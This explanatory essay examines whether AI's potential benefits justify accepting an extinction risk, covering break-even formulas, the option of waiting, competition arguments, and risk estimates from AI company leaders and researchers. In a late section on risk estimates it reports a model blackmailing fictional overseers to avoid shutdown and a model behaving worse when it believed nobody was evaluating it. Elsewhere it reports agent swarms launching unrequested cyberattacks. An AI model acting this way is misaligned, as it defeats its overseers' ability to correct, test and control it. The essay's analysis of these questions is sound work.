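# Does AI's upside justify accepting a risk of extinction? The expected-value argument and its parts

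## The argument and its parts

The expected-value argument for advanced AI holds that the benefits are likely to be so large that humanity should accept some risk of extinction to get them. It mainly concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The argument attracts interest because it is puzzling that several leaders of the foremost AI companies are building a technology they say could kill everyone. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) points out in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that ignorance does not explain this, since Sam Altman of OpenAI has spoken of "lights out for all of us" and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of catastrophe, a broader category than extinction, at 10 to 25 per cent.

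Someone who believes this and builds anyway may be reckless, or may be giving in to commercial pressure. But there is also a line of reasoning that would make the belief and the decision compatible:

1. If advanced AI goes well, the benefit is vast.
2. Building it carries an extinction risk, p, which is the probability that it kills all humans.
3. The benefit, multiplied by the chance of getting it (1 − p), exceeds the value of not building.
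4. Therefore humanity should build it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom works out a detailed version of the expected-value argument, as it applies to people alive today, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He adds that the analysis does not on its own imply any particular policy. In a hostile reply, *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström reads Bostrom as concluding that the gains outweigh even a fairly large risk of total disaster, and he regards the disclaimer as a way of escaping responsibility for that conclusion.

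The step from premise 3 to the conclusion depends on an unstated rule: people ought to choose whichever option has the higher expected value.

### Expected value

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving* gives the example of a donor who can either give away $1 billion for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of giving away $15 billion. The gamble has an expected value of 0.1 × $15 billion, or $1.5 billion, so a donor who maximises expected value would take it despite the 90 per cent chance of giving nothing.

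The same odds look worse to a person who would keep the money. A sure $1 million would change most people's lives, and another $14 million would add much less than fourteen times as much, so it makes sense to take the million. That choice still follows the expected-value rule if the calculation uses the money's value to its owner rather than the number of dollars. The same difficulty arises with years of life. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once.

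Following the rule leads to stranger choices when everything is at stake. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, the economist Tyler Cowen describes a game with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance that it all disappears. Playing has an expected value of 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 Earths, against 1 for declining, so the rule favours playing, and favours it again each time the game is offered. Over ten rounds the expected value climbs to about 1.22 Earths, while the chance that anything still exists falls to about 0.12 per cent. The expected value comes from that rare case, in which there are 1,024 Earths. Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had just said that one should be neutral about risk where social welfare is concerned, and he stood by this, replying that repeated play might also lead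 to "an enormously valuable existence". Anyone who finds that answer absurd has a reason to doubt the rule, or to doubt that a thousand Earths are worth a thousand times as much as one.

Repetition matters for AI too, because companies release one model after another. A developer who accepts a 2 per cent extinction risk for one model would presumably accept it for the next, and so would its competitors. Häggström observes that after a few dozen such releases humanity is more likely extinct than alive; at 2 per cent each, the chance of survival falls below one half with the thirty-fifth release. For the argument to work, p has to be the total risk over the whole course of development.

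A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which sounds unacceptable for a single product. Häggström takes that figure seriously but does not treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still dispute whether one may multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. The dispute matters less for the risks he thinks AI companies are actually running, which he puts well into double-digit percentages.

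### The break-even condition

Let V be the value of the future if building goes well, and N the value of not building. Set the value of extinction at zero. Building then has an expected value of (1 − p) × V, plus p × 0 for the case in which everyone dies, and it is the better choice when

(1 − p) × V > N

which rearranges to

p < 1 − N/V.

The break-even risk, at which building and not building have equal expected value, is 1 − N/V. It depends only on the ratio of N to V. The break-even risk is 50 per cent if success would make the future twice as good as not building would, 90 per cent if ten times as good, and about 1 per cent if only 1 per cent better. The argument therefore requires a benefit that is vast compared with what humanity would have without taking the risk, not just vast in absolute terms.

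Much of the disagreement about the right analogy for AI stems from disagreement about this ratio. Häggström begins with a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge to save five minutes, at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. Here N is almost equal to V. If the passengers have forty years left to live, five minutes is about one four-millionth of what they stand to lose, so the break-even risk is about one in four million, far below the driver's 1 per cent. Häggström grants that AI might do far more good than saving five minutes, but he thinks the much greater stakes and the lack of any reliable estimate of p call for even more restraint than in the taxi.

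Bostrom prefers the case of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery. If the patient would live six months without the operation and ten years after a successful one, the break-even risk is 95 per cent. Bostrom argues that "the baseline is not safe" because everyone now alive will eventually die and humanity faces threats besides AI.

Published estimates of the break-even risk therefore range from 97 per cent in Bostrom's simplest model, which counts years of life, to 0.28 per cent for a one-off risk in an economic model from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025).

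Setting extinction at zero is itself a substantive assumption, because it makes extinction the worst thing that can happen. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the web forum LessWrong, one reader objected that AI might do worse than kill everyone, for instance by leaving large numbers of people in inescapable servitude to whoever controlled it. If such an outcome has probability s and value −W, the condition becomes

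(1 − p − s) × V − s × W > N

and even a small s can reverse the verdict if W is large enough. A correction in the opposite direction comes from Bostrom, who notes that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human interests, would not necessarily kill everyone. The probability of losing control of AI may thus be higher than p.

Break-even risk comes from a calculation, but people also hold direct opinions about how much risk is tolerable. In *Should GPT exist?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and said that his own might be as high as 0.02. Häggström uses the term more broadly, for whatever probability of extinction by AI someone finds acceptable, and that sense is the useful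 one here. A person can consistently calculate a break-even risk of 90 per cent and have a Faust parameter of 2 per cent if they reject the expected-value rule or distrust the estimate of V used in the calculation.

### What "not building" can mean

So far N has stood for "not building", which may mean never building superintelligence, building it later, or building something safer. The table uses invented numbers, with the value of success today set at 100, to show how much the result depends on which of these N stands for.

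| Alternative to building now | Value of the alternative | Break-even risk of building now |
|---|---|---|
| Never build | 20 | 80% |
| Build something safer, with no extinction risk and 60% of the benefit | 60 | 40% |
| Wait ten years, which costs 5% of the benefit and cuts the risk to 2% | 0.98 × 95 = 93.1 | 6.9% |

With these numbers, a project with a 25 per cent extinction risk has a higher expected value than never building, but a lower one than waiting ten years.

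The gamble on advanced AI is easiest to justify when the alternative is never building it. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) supposes that humanity faces some risk of extinction every year from other causes, such as engineered pandemics or nuclear war. If that yearly risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, extinction is certain in the long run, so any gamble that might end the danger is better than doing nothing, however poor the odds. But many people who want AI development to stop do not propose stopping it for ever. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose reply to Bostrom appears in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, says that anyone who thinks people worried about extinction want humanity never to build advanced AI has not been paying attention. On Bostrom's reading, even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a treaty of unlimited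 duration, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

Against them the relevant comparison is with building later, and Binder's model shows how it works. Call the yearly background risk λ, and let the risk from deploying superintelligence, r, fall at a rate k each year as safety research advances. One more year of waiting costs humanity a fraction λ of its chance of survival. It also raises the chance that deployment succeeds, by a fraction k × r/(1 − r). Waiting pays for as long as the gain exceeds the cost, and the two are equal when

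r = λ/(λ + k).

With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year and a deployment risk r that falls by 10 per cent a year, humanity should wait until r is down to about 1 per cent. Under the same model, almost any gamble was acceptable when the alternative was never building, but the option to wait lowers the acceptable risk to about 1 per cent. This result depends on safety research making steady progress. If k, the rate at which r falls, is close to zero, waiting achieves little and the acceptable risk rises again.

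Waiting also looks worse if one counts the deaths that occur in the meantime. Bostrom puts these at 170,000 a day. In his models, which measure everything in the lifespans of people now alive, the best delay is usually much shorter than it would be in a model about the survival of the species. He also doubts that a pause would go as planned, since a moratorium presented as temporary could become permanent. N should include that possibility. If the ten-year wait in the table had a one-in-ten chance of becoming permanent, its value would drop from 93.1 to about 85.8 and the break-even risk of building now would double, to about 14 per cent.

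A safer technology changes the expected-value calculation because it provides part of AI's benefit without the danger and can reduce the harm from waiting. Bostrom gives the example of medical progress that we expect to cut age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years. Most people could then expect to live through a fifty-year postponement, with a lower total risk of death than they would face over ten years of waiting today. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away. A reader in the LessWrong discussion objected that the paper models the pace of safety research in great detail but never estimates how likely ordinary biotechnology is to deliver long lives within the next few decades. The reader argued that we need this estimate to know how much of the benefit requires the risk.

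### Whose interests count

V and N also depend on whose lives we count. On the person-affecting view, only the interests of people who exist now, or who will exist whatever we choose, matter. Extinction is then bad because of what those people lose, and a good enough chance of rescuing them from ageing and disease can outweigh the risk.

On the impersonal view, the lives of possible future people also count. The loss from extinction then includes all the lives that would have followed, and N is large even if everyone alive today dies at the usual age.

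Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view for the purposes of his paper, but said in the LessWrong discussion that he would not endorse it all things considered.

### Arguments from competition

Developers and their defenders often also argue that someone else would build the technology anyway, or that a rival country must not build it first. Elon Musk, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), has indicated that he takes part in the race because he believes it would happen without him. Both reasons compare one party building with another party building, and leave out the option of nobody building. Someone can accept either of them while believing that (1 − p) × V is smaller than N and that humanity would be better off if everybody stopped. Under Binder's formula, for example, a government that puts its own risk of destruction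 at 1 per cent a year, ten times the background risk assumed for humanity, would deploy at a risk of about 9 per cent, although the best policy for humanity is to wait until the risk falls to 1 per cent. The expected-value argument makes the stronger claim that the gamble is good for humanity. One way to tell which argument a person holds is to ask about a treaty that reliably stopped every country and company for good. Someone moved only by competition would have no reason left to build, whereas a believer in the expected-value argument would regard the treaty as a terrible loss.

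## What AI company leaders have said about benefits and risks

The heads of the leading AI companies often predict enormous benefits and admit a serious chance of disaster, but they rarely say that the first justifies the second. Their statements fall into three groups:

- an explicit trade, in which the speaker says that the benefits of AI outweigh a risk of extinction;
- benefits and risks side by side, with nothing about how much benefit would make up for how much risk;
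- risk as a reason to take part, in which the speaker says that AI will be safer if careful people help to build it.

Only an explicit trade is a version of the expected-value argument.

### Amodei's essays

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei describes what a world with powerful AI might look like "if everything goes right". He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work on its own for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. He predicts that it would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That might make it possible to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths by 95 per cent or more, cure most mental illness and extend the human lifespan to about 150 years. He also hopes that AI will lift billions of people out of poverty and strengthen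 democracy, though he is less confident about the political benefits than the medical ones.

Amodei gives no probability for this future, says he does not know whether it is realistic, and does not weigh it against the chance of extinction. He writes that he concentrates on risks because they are "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future, which makes the benefits a reason to reduce the risk. In the notation of the break-even condition, he describes V, the value of success, and leaves out p and N. He also thinks that market forces make the basic development of AI inevitable, while the risks depend on what people do. If he is right, nobody can choose whether AI is built, so humanity has no gamble to accept or decline.

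*The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published in January 2026, is about the risks. He asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing in about 2027. Its inhabitants might turn on everybody else, help terrorists make biological weapons, or give a dictator or a company control of the world. Even if they were peaceful, they might put huge numbers of people out of work or change human life faster than society could cope with. Some of the dangers he describes would mean human extinction. For example, an AI might conclude that humans deserve extermination because they eat animals, or mistake the world for a video game in which it has to defeat all the other players.

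He calls AI escaping control "a real risk with a measurable probability" but puts no number on it. He denies that it is inevitable, or even probable, from first principles, and he thinks "our odds are good" if people act decisively and carefully.

His argument for carrying on despite these dangers is based on competition rather than expected value. The formula for powerful AI is so simple, he argues, that if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian states would keep going. He calls stopping, or even substantially slowing down, "fundamentally untenable". The most he thinks possible is to deny autocracies advanced chips and use the resulting lead of a few years to build more carefully.

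By September 2026 Amodei had become much more favourable to slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he repeats the promise of cures for most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, along with faster growth, abundance and a revival of democracy. But he now says that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors and because, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage, though he doesn't say how likely this is.

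In the same essay, Amodei compares three options without putting a value on any of them. He writes that holding back from AI altogether would either deprive humanity of its benefits or hand the technology to authoritarian states, but he also thinks building it too quickly is reckless. The third option is a middle way, which Anthropic has looked for.

Amodei's case for slowing down does have the same structure as the calculation about waiting. He believes that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. He says a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. In Binder's model of waiting, his view implies that k, the rate at which safety research reduces the risk, was close to zero in 2023 and is now large. Suppose that the risk is 25 per cent and that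 a two-year slowdown would halve it. The chance of survival would rise from 75 to 87.5 per cent, and slowing down would have the higher expected value unless it reduced the benefit by more than a seventh. These numbers are invented, but anyone who favours a slowdown for Amodei's reasons must assume something like them.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei recalls that when he was starting out in the field, people sometimes asked whether AI's benefits were worth its risks, or imagined that building it was like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster. He thought this "fundamentally the wrong way to look at the situation", because the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. With the right choices, he says, people can make the risks very small. He still opposes stopping or pausing because he believes that authoritarian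 states must not get there first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, he says, "we would stop".

The benefits are one of his reasons for calling a halt undesirable as well as infeasible, and he would presumably regard a reliable worldwide ban as a loss. But he supports building AI only if it can be done safely. A promise to stop implies that there is some level of risk he would not accept for the sake of the benefits. That limit is his Faust parameter in Häggström's sense, and he does not specify it when explaining his position.

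### Amodei's probabilities

Amodei gave the estimate that critics usually quote, 10 to 25 per cent, on the podcast *The Logan Bartlett Show* in October 2023. He was estimating the chance that something would go catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation. He included misuse by people and governments as well as failures of the AI itself, so the figure covers much more than extinction.

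Amodei's latest figure is 25 per cent, from 17 September 2025. At the Axios AI+ DC Summit, the interviewer Jim VandeHei asked for his "p(doom)", a slang term for the probability that AI ends in disaster. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explains the term as referring specifically to the destruction of humanity. Amodei said that he hated the term and answered in vaguer language, putting the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent. He also spoke of a "75% chance that things go really, really well", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*. TechRadar interpreted the bad outcomes as including misuse and threats to social systems as well as threats to human existence.

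Journalists do not always preserve this difference. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) defined p(doom) as the probability that superintelligent AI destroys humanity, then gave Amodei's as 10 to 25 per cent. A later article, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), notes that some people use "doom" for literal extinction and others for the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society, and it reports Amodei's range as the chance of a "catastrophic outcome".

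Since then Amodei has avoided giving a number. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. CNN's Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he agreed and what probability he would give, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?* quotes more of his answer about the probability, in which he said there was "some chance that things will go wrong", but "it's not all that high". He said he used to give unconditional probabilities because they were an easy way to express himself, but now preferred to say that the chance of something going wrong is very low if the world takes the right path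 and could be higher than 10 per cent if it takes the wrong one.

Amodei mentioned 10 per cent as an example of the kind of statement he wanted to avoid, so reporting it as a new estimate would be a mistake. It is also unclear whether he has become more optimistic since 2025, because someone could describe either 10 or 25 per cent as not all that high.

Splitting the risk into paths is informative, but there is still a total. Let q be the probability that the world takes the right path, p₁ the risk on that path, and p₂ the risk on the wrong one. Then

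p = q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₂.

If p₁ is 2 per cent, p₂ is 40 per cent and the world has a 40 per cent chance of taking the right path, the total risk is 24.8 per cent, about the same as Amodei's last figure. Someone who could choose the path would face a risk of only 2 per cent, but Amodei says that the industry, and to some extent the world, would have to work together to take it. Until they do, anyone who decides to build accepts a risk closer to the total. Separating the risk by path, as Amodei does, is more useful for deciding what to do next. For example, doubling the chance of the right path, from 40 to 80 per cent, would reduce the total to 9.6 per cent.

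Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private. If so, the published figures are lower than what these people believe. This is one former employee's account of private conversations, though he was in a position to hear them at two companies. One colleague, Evan Hubinger, did speak openly. He is an alignment researcher at Anthropic, whose job is to keep AI systems' goals in line with human intentions. He put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10 per cent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. His estimate is for extinction itself, within ten years according to International Business Times, but he is a researcher and does not run a company.

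### Altman, Hassabis, Pichai and Musk

In a January 2023 interview with the journalist Connie Loizos, Sam Altman said that AI's best case was so good he found it hard to imagine, and that the bad case was "lights out for all of us." He then stressed the importance of safety research. He did not say how likely either case was, or that the chance of the good one made the risk of the bad one acceptable.

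In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expects AI to make intelligence and energy abundant in the 2030s and to speed up science enormously. He acknowledges serious safety problems and wants developers to solve the alignment problem before making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He again describes both benefits and risks without giving a probability of disaster or saying how much risk the benefits would justify. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that after Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Altman said he agreed and that pacing had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks.

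Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help end disease within a decade or so. That July, on Lex Fridman's podcast, he declined to give a p(doom) because a number would suggest a precision that does not exist. He said only that the risk was more than zero and probably not negligible. In May 2023, Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no probability and did not mention benefits.

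Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told Fridman in 2025 that he was optimistic even though "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". As Axios summarises his reasoning, the higher the risk gets, the more likely people are to unite to prevent a catastrophe. If this is right, p stays low because people notice that it is rising. The argument works for dangers that give a visible warning while there is still time to act. Amodei worries that an AI might behave well during tests and badly afterwards, which would give little warning.

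Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has come closest to explicitly accepting a risk of extinction in exchange for AI's benefits. At the Abundance Summit in March 2024, he put the chance that AI ends humanity at about 10 or 20 per cent, and added that he thought the probable positive scenario outweighed the negative one. He apparently judged the risk worth taking, but the remark is short, and "outweighed" could simply mean that a good outcome was more likely than a bad one. He also didn't say what humanity could have without AI, so his comparison leaves out N.

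His other remarks suggest different motives, including his belief that the race would happen without him. In July 2025, at the launch of his company's model Grok 4, he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. That personal preference gives nobody else a reason to accept the risk. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he too endorsed Amodei's call to pace development, though he thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

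| Speaker | Date and occasion | What the speaker said | Outcome meant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | January 2023, interview with Connie Loizos | "lights out for all of us"; no probability | Apparently extinction |
| Amodei | October 2023, *The Logan Bartlett Show* | 10 to 25 per cent | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation |
| Musk | March 2024, Abundance Summit | About 10 or 20 per cent | The end of humanity |
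| Hassabis | July 2025, Lex Fridman's podcast | More than zero; no figure | "Doom", not further defined |
| Amodei | September 2025, Axios AI+ DC Summit | 25 per cent | Things go "really, really badly" |
| Amodei | September 2026, CNN | "some chance", "not all that high" | Something goes wrong |

### Risk as a reason to take part

Amodei cites AI's dangers as a reason for founding Anthropic. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his colleagues left OpenAI partly because they did not feel its leadership was "taking these things seriously". In his November essay, he describes the theory behind Anthropic as a "Race to the Top", in which the company would show that careful practices were commercially possible and competitors would copy them to attract staff and customers. For example, when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that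 reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

This argument does not depend on how good AI would be. Suppose the world faces a 25 per cent risk without Anthropic and a 24 per cent risk with it, and the benefits of success are the same in both cases. The expected value is then higher with Anthropic because p is lower, whether the benefits are vast or modest.

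It is hard to establish whether the risk does fall. Nobody can observe what the AI industry would have been like without Anthropic, and the claim that the company's record supports the strategy comes from Amodei himself. He concedes that there is a tension. A leading company has more influence over the others, but it also accelerates the field, which raises the risk for everyone if safety research needs time. His critics can accept that Anthropic is more careful than its competitors and still think it has made matters worse. When Coxon resigned, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, as NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?* reports. In his reply, Amodei recalled Coxon also saying that Anthropic was the most responsible player.

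### What critics have inferred

Häggström describes Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* and Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as papers that argue for AI accelerationism, broadly the policy of pressing ahead as fast as possible. He worries that Bostrom's calculation of what people stand to gain and lose will encourage Amodei to press ahead. Amodei's essay gives no comparable calculation. Häggström points to Amodei's insistence on advancing AI's capabilities and to the essay's rousing last paragraph, which ends "We have no time to lose". The essay contains both, but Amodei's stated reason for going ahead is that nobody could stop everyone else.

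In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says that Amodei affirms his commitment to racing, arguing that others will go ahead regardless. Mowshowitz objects to Amodei admitting that AI might kill everyone and then warning people not to speak too plainly about it or call for anything that requires too much sacrifice.

Critics can also argue that if Amodei believes there is a 25 per cent chance of disaster and builds AI anyway, he must think the other 75 per cent is worth the risk. This follows only if his decision determines whether humanity runs the risk, which he denies. The inference is more persuasive when it starts from his opposition to a halt, because he says a halt would be undesirable even if it were feasible. He would answer that the risk can be made very small. Critics who doubt this disagree with him mainly about p, and might agree with him about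 how much risk the benefits could justify.

### What a risk estimate means

Amodei's 25 per cent figure expresses a degree of belief. He is about as confident of a bad outcome as he would be of drawing a heart from a pack of cards. An insurer who estimates that 1 per cent of the houses in a district will flood this year can use records of many houses over many years, but no such record exists for superintelligence because nobody has built it.

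Forecasters can sometimes show that their probability estimates are reliable. If it rains on about a quarter of the days when a meteorologist predicts a 25 per cent chance of rain, her forecasts are well calibrated. Nobody can build up such a record on human extinction, and the outcome will provide little evidence about who was right. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to compare the estimates. If one person puts the risk at 5 per cent, another puts it at 50, and humanity survives, the result favours the first by less than two to one, because they gave survival probabilities of 95 and 50 per cent.

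In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled its off switch after being told it was about to be shut down. Researchers can count how often this happens, but they have no accepted way to convert that count into a probability that a far more capable system kills everyone. The counts may also be misleading. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could recognise that it was in a test, and when researchers altered a model's internal beliefs so that it thought nobody was evaluating it, it behaved worse.

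Without a method, people rely on judgement and experience. Amodei thinks that people who do not build AI every day badly underestimate how often neat theoretical arguments turn out to be wrong. Häggström replies that if Amodei has learned from laboratory work why the gloomy predictions should fail, he owes everyone the reasoning. This is a fair request because outsiders cannot check an estimate that rests on unexplained experience.

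Informed people disagree widely about the risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99 per cent, while Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, puts the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. Yann LeCun, who founded the company AMI Labs, calls any figure a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. They may disagree partly because they are answering different questions, since an estimate can cover ten years or a century and may or may not assume that someone builds superintelligence.

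Speakers also have an interest in how large the danger sounds. When Hubinger gave his figure, many people took it for a gaffe or for fear marketing by a company about to go public, although Axios points out that prominent figures in AI had been saying similar things for years. A company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to make the danger sound small. These interests don't show that an estimate is wrong, but they are reasons to ask for the argument behind it.

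Despite these weaknesses, the expected-value argument needs an estimate of p. Whether p is 10 or 25 per cent hardly matters when the alternative is a very poor future, but it can change the conclusion when the alternative is a safer technology or a delay.

A figure for catastrophe cannot simply take the place of p, because humanity might survive a catastrophe. Let c be the probability of any catastrophe, including extinction, and L the value of the future after a catastrophe that people survive. The expected value of building is then

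(1 − c) × V + (c − p) × L.

Suppose V is 100, c is 25 per cent, p is 5 per cent and L is 30. Building is then worth 75 + 6 = 81, or 75 if the whole 25 per cent is treated as extinction. A ten-year wait was worth 93.1 in the earlier example, so waiting is better either way. But if humanity would recover almost completely, so that L was 95, building would be worth 94, slightly more than waiting. Amodei's 25 per cent can therefore support either building or waiting, depending on how much of it is extinction and how bad the rest would be.

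### What AI researchers expect

Some AI researchers, like company leaders, have both great hopes and great fears. In late 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. It asked them to divide 100 per cent between five possible long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the worst. The median answer for "extremely bad" was 5 per cent and the mean was 9 per cent.

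About 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, nearly half still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes. Of the pessimists, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to extremely good ones. Most researchers thought both very good and very bad outcomes were possible, so Amodei's and Musk's mix of optimism and fear was common in the field.

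Only about 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted for the survey took part, and they may have had stronger views than the rest. People who are skilled at building AI are also not necessarily skilled at predicting its effects on the world. The answers varied with the wording too. When AI Impacts asked more directly about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the version of the question.

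A researcher can think good outcomes are more likely than bad ones without accepting the gamble. For example, someone could give AI a 90 per cent chance of going well and still want to wait until the chance was 99 per cent. AI Impacts also asked researchers whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity's future, and their answers were divided.

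## How large the benefit is, and how much of it needs the risky step

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that powerful AI will bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". The expected-value argument depends on how credible this prediction is. It also depends on how much of the benefit people could get without running the extinction risk, because only the remainder counts in favour of taking that risk.

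### The reasoning behind the "compressed 21st century"

Amodei rejects both the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world in days and the idea that experiments and institutions limit progress so tightly that more intelligence would add very little. He starts from the economic point that an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. Likewise, extra intelligence is valuable only where a shortage of intelligence is holding a project back.

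He thinks that biology is short of intelligence, for these reasons:

1. About one major discovery a year, often a new way of measuring or altering living things, accounts for more than half of all progress in the field. His examples include the gene-editing technique CRISPR and mRNA vaccines.
2. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or large budgets.
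3. Many of the discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it.
4. Most of them do not depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once.

If all this is right, millions of copies of a highly capable AI researcher could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Amodei has in mind an AI that does a biologist's whole job, including choosing experiments, directing robots or human technicians, and inventing new instruments. This is his answer to biologists who say that AI can analyse data but cannot produce better data.

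The CRISPR example is less persuasive than it looks, because bacteria have thousands of odd features and this one stands out as worth 25 years of attention only in hindsight. But an AI workforce could investigate many of them at once, without having to guess which ones mattered.

Amodei concedes several limits. Cells grow at their own pace, animal experiments take months, and human studies can take decades. Clear data are scarce, living things are extremely complicated, and laws and habits change slowly. Suppose a project takes ten years, two of them spent waiting for cells, animals and patients. If AI did the other eight years' work a hundred times faster, the project would still take about 2.1 years, less than a fivefold speedup. Amodei answers that many projects could run in parallel. He can imagine 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but he doubts that anyone could fit 100 years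 of progress into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

Amodei expects clinical trials to become less of an obstacle as drugs improve. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months, and researchers need a huge study to detect so small an effect. A smaller study is enough for a drug that works very well. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei assumes a good drug would take about a year from start to finish.

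### The forecasts

Amodei says that his list of predictions has no rigorous method behind it and will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

| Area | Forecast for 5 to 10 years after powerful AI | Reservation or supporting trend |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Drug-resistant hospital strains may hold out |
| Cancer | At least 95 per cent fewer cases and deaths | Some rare cancers may persist |
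| Genetic disease | Prevention of most cases, and perhaps cures for most people who already have one | Diseases that affect a large share of the body's cells may be the last to go |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Heart disease, diabetes and most other illnesses | Better treatment | Deaths from heart disease have already fallen by more than half |
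| Lifespan | About 150 years | Nobody could confirm it within the period |
| Mental illness | Cures for most, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction | Conditions rooted in the brain's structure may be harder |
| Health in poor countries | About half of the new health benefits reach even the poorest countries | Needs a huge effort by charities and governments |
| Poverty | Economic growth of 20 per cent a year in the developing world | A "dream scenario", not what happens by default |

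Some of Amodei's predictions go beyond the trends he bases them on. He notes that death rates from cancer have been falling by about 2 per cent a year. At that rate they would fall by 64 per cent in 50 years and by 87 per cent in 100, and would take almost 150 years to fall by 95 per cent. Life expectancy nearly doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 to about 75, and he supposes that a compressed century could double it again. But the first doubling came mostly from preventing the deaths of children, whereas the second would require slowing ageing. Amodei acknowledges this difference but still relies on the long-run trend.

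The poverty forecast is the least secure. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10 per cent a year in the late 20th century. Amodei hopes that better economic decisions could produce that rate again, and that the spread of new technology could add another 10 per cent. At 20 per cent a year, income per head in sub-Saharan Africa would rise from about $2,000 to about $12,400 in ten years. But he is less confident about this than about medicine, because corruption and weak institutions do not come mainly from a lack of intelligence.

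### Drugs designed with AI

As of October 2026, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. But quite a few have reached human trials, and the results so far show which parts of drug development AI has improved.

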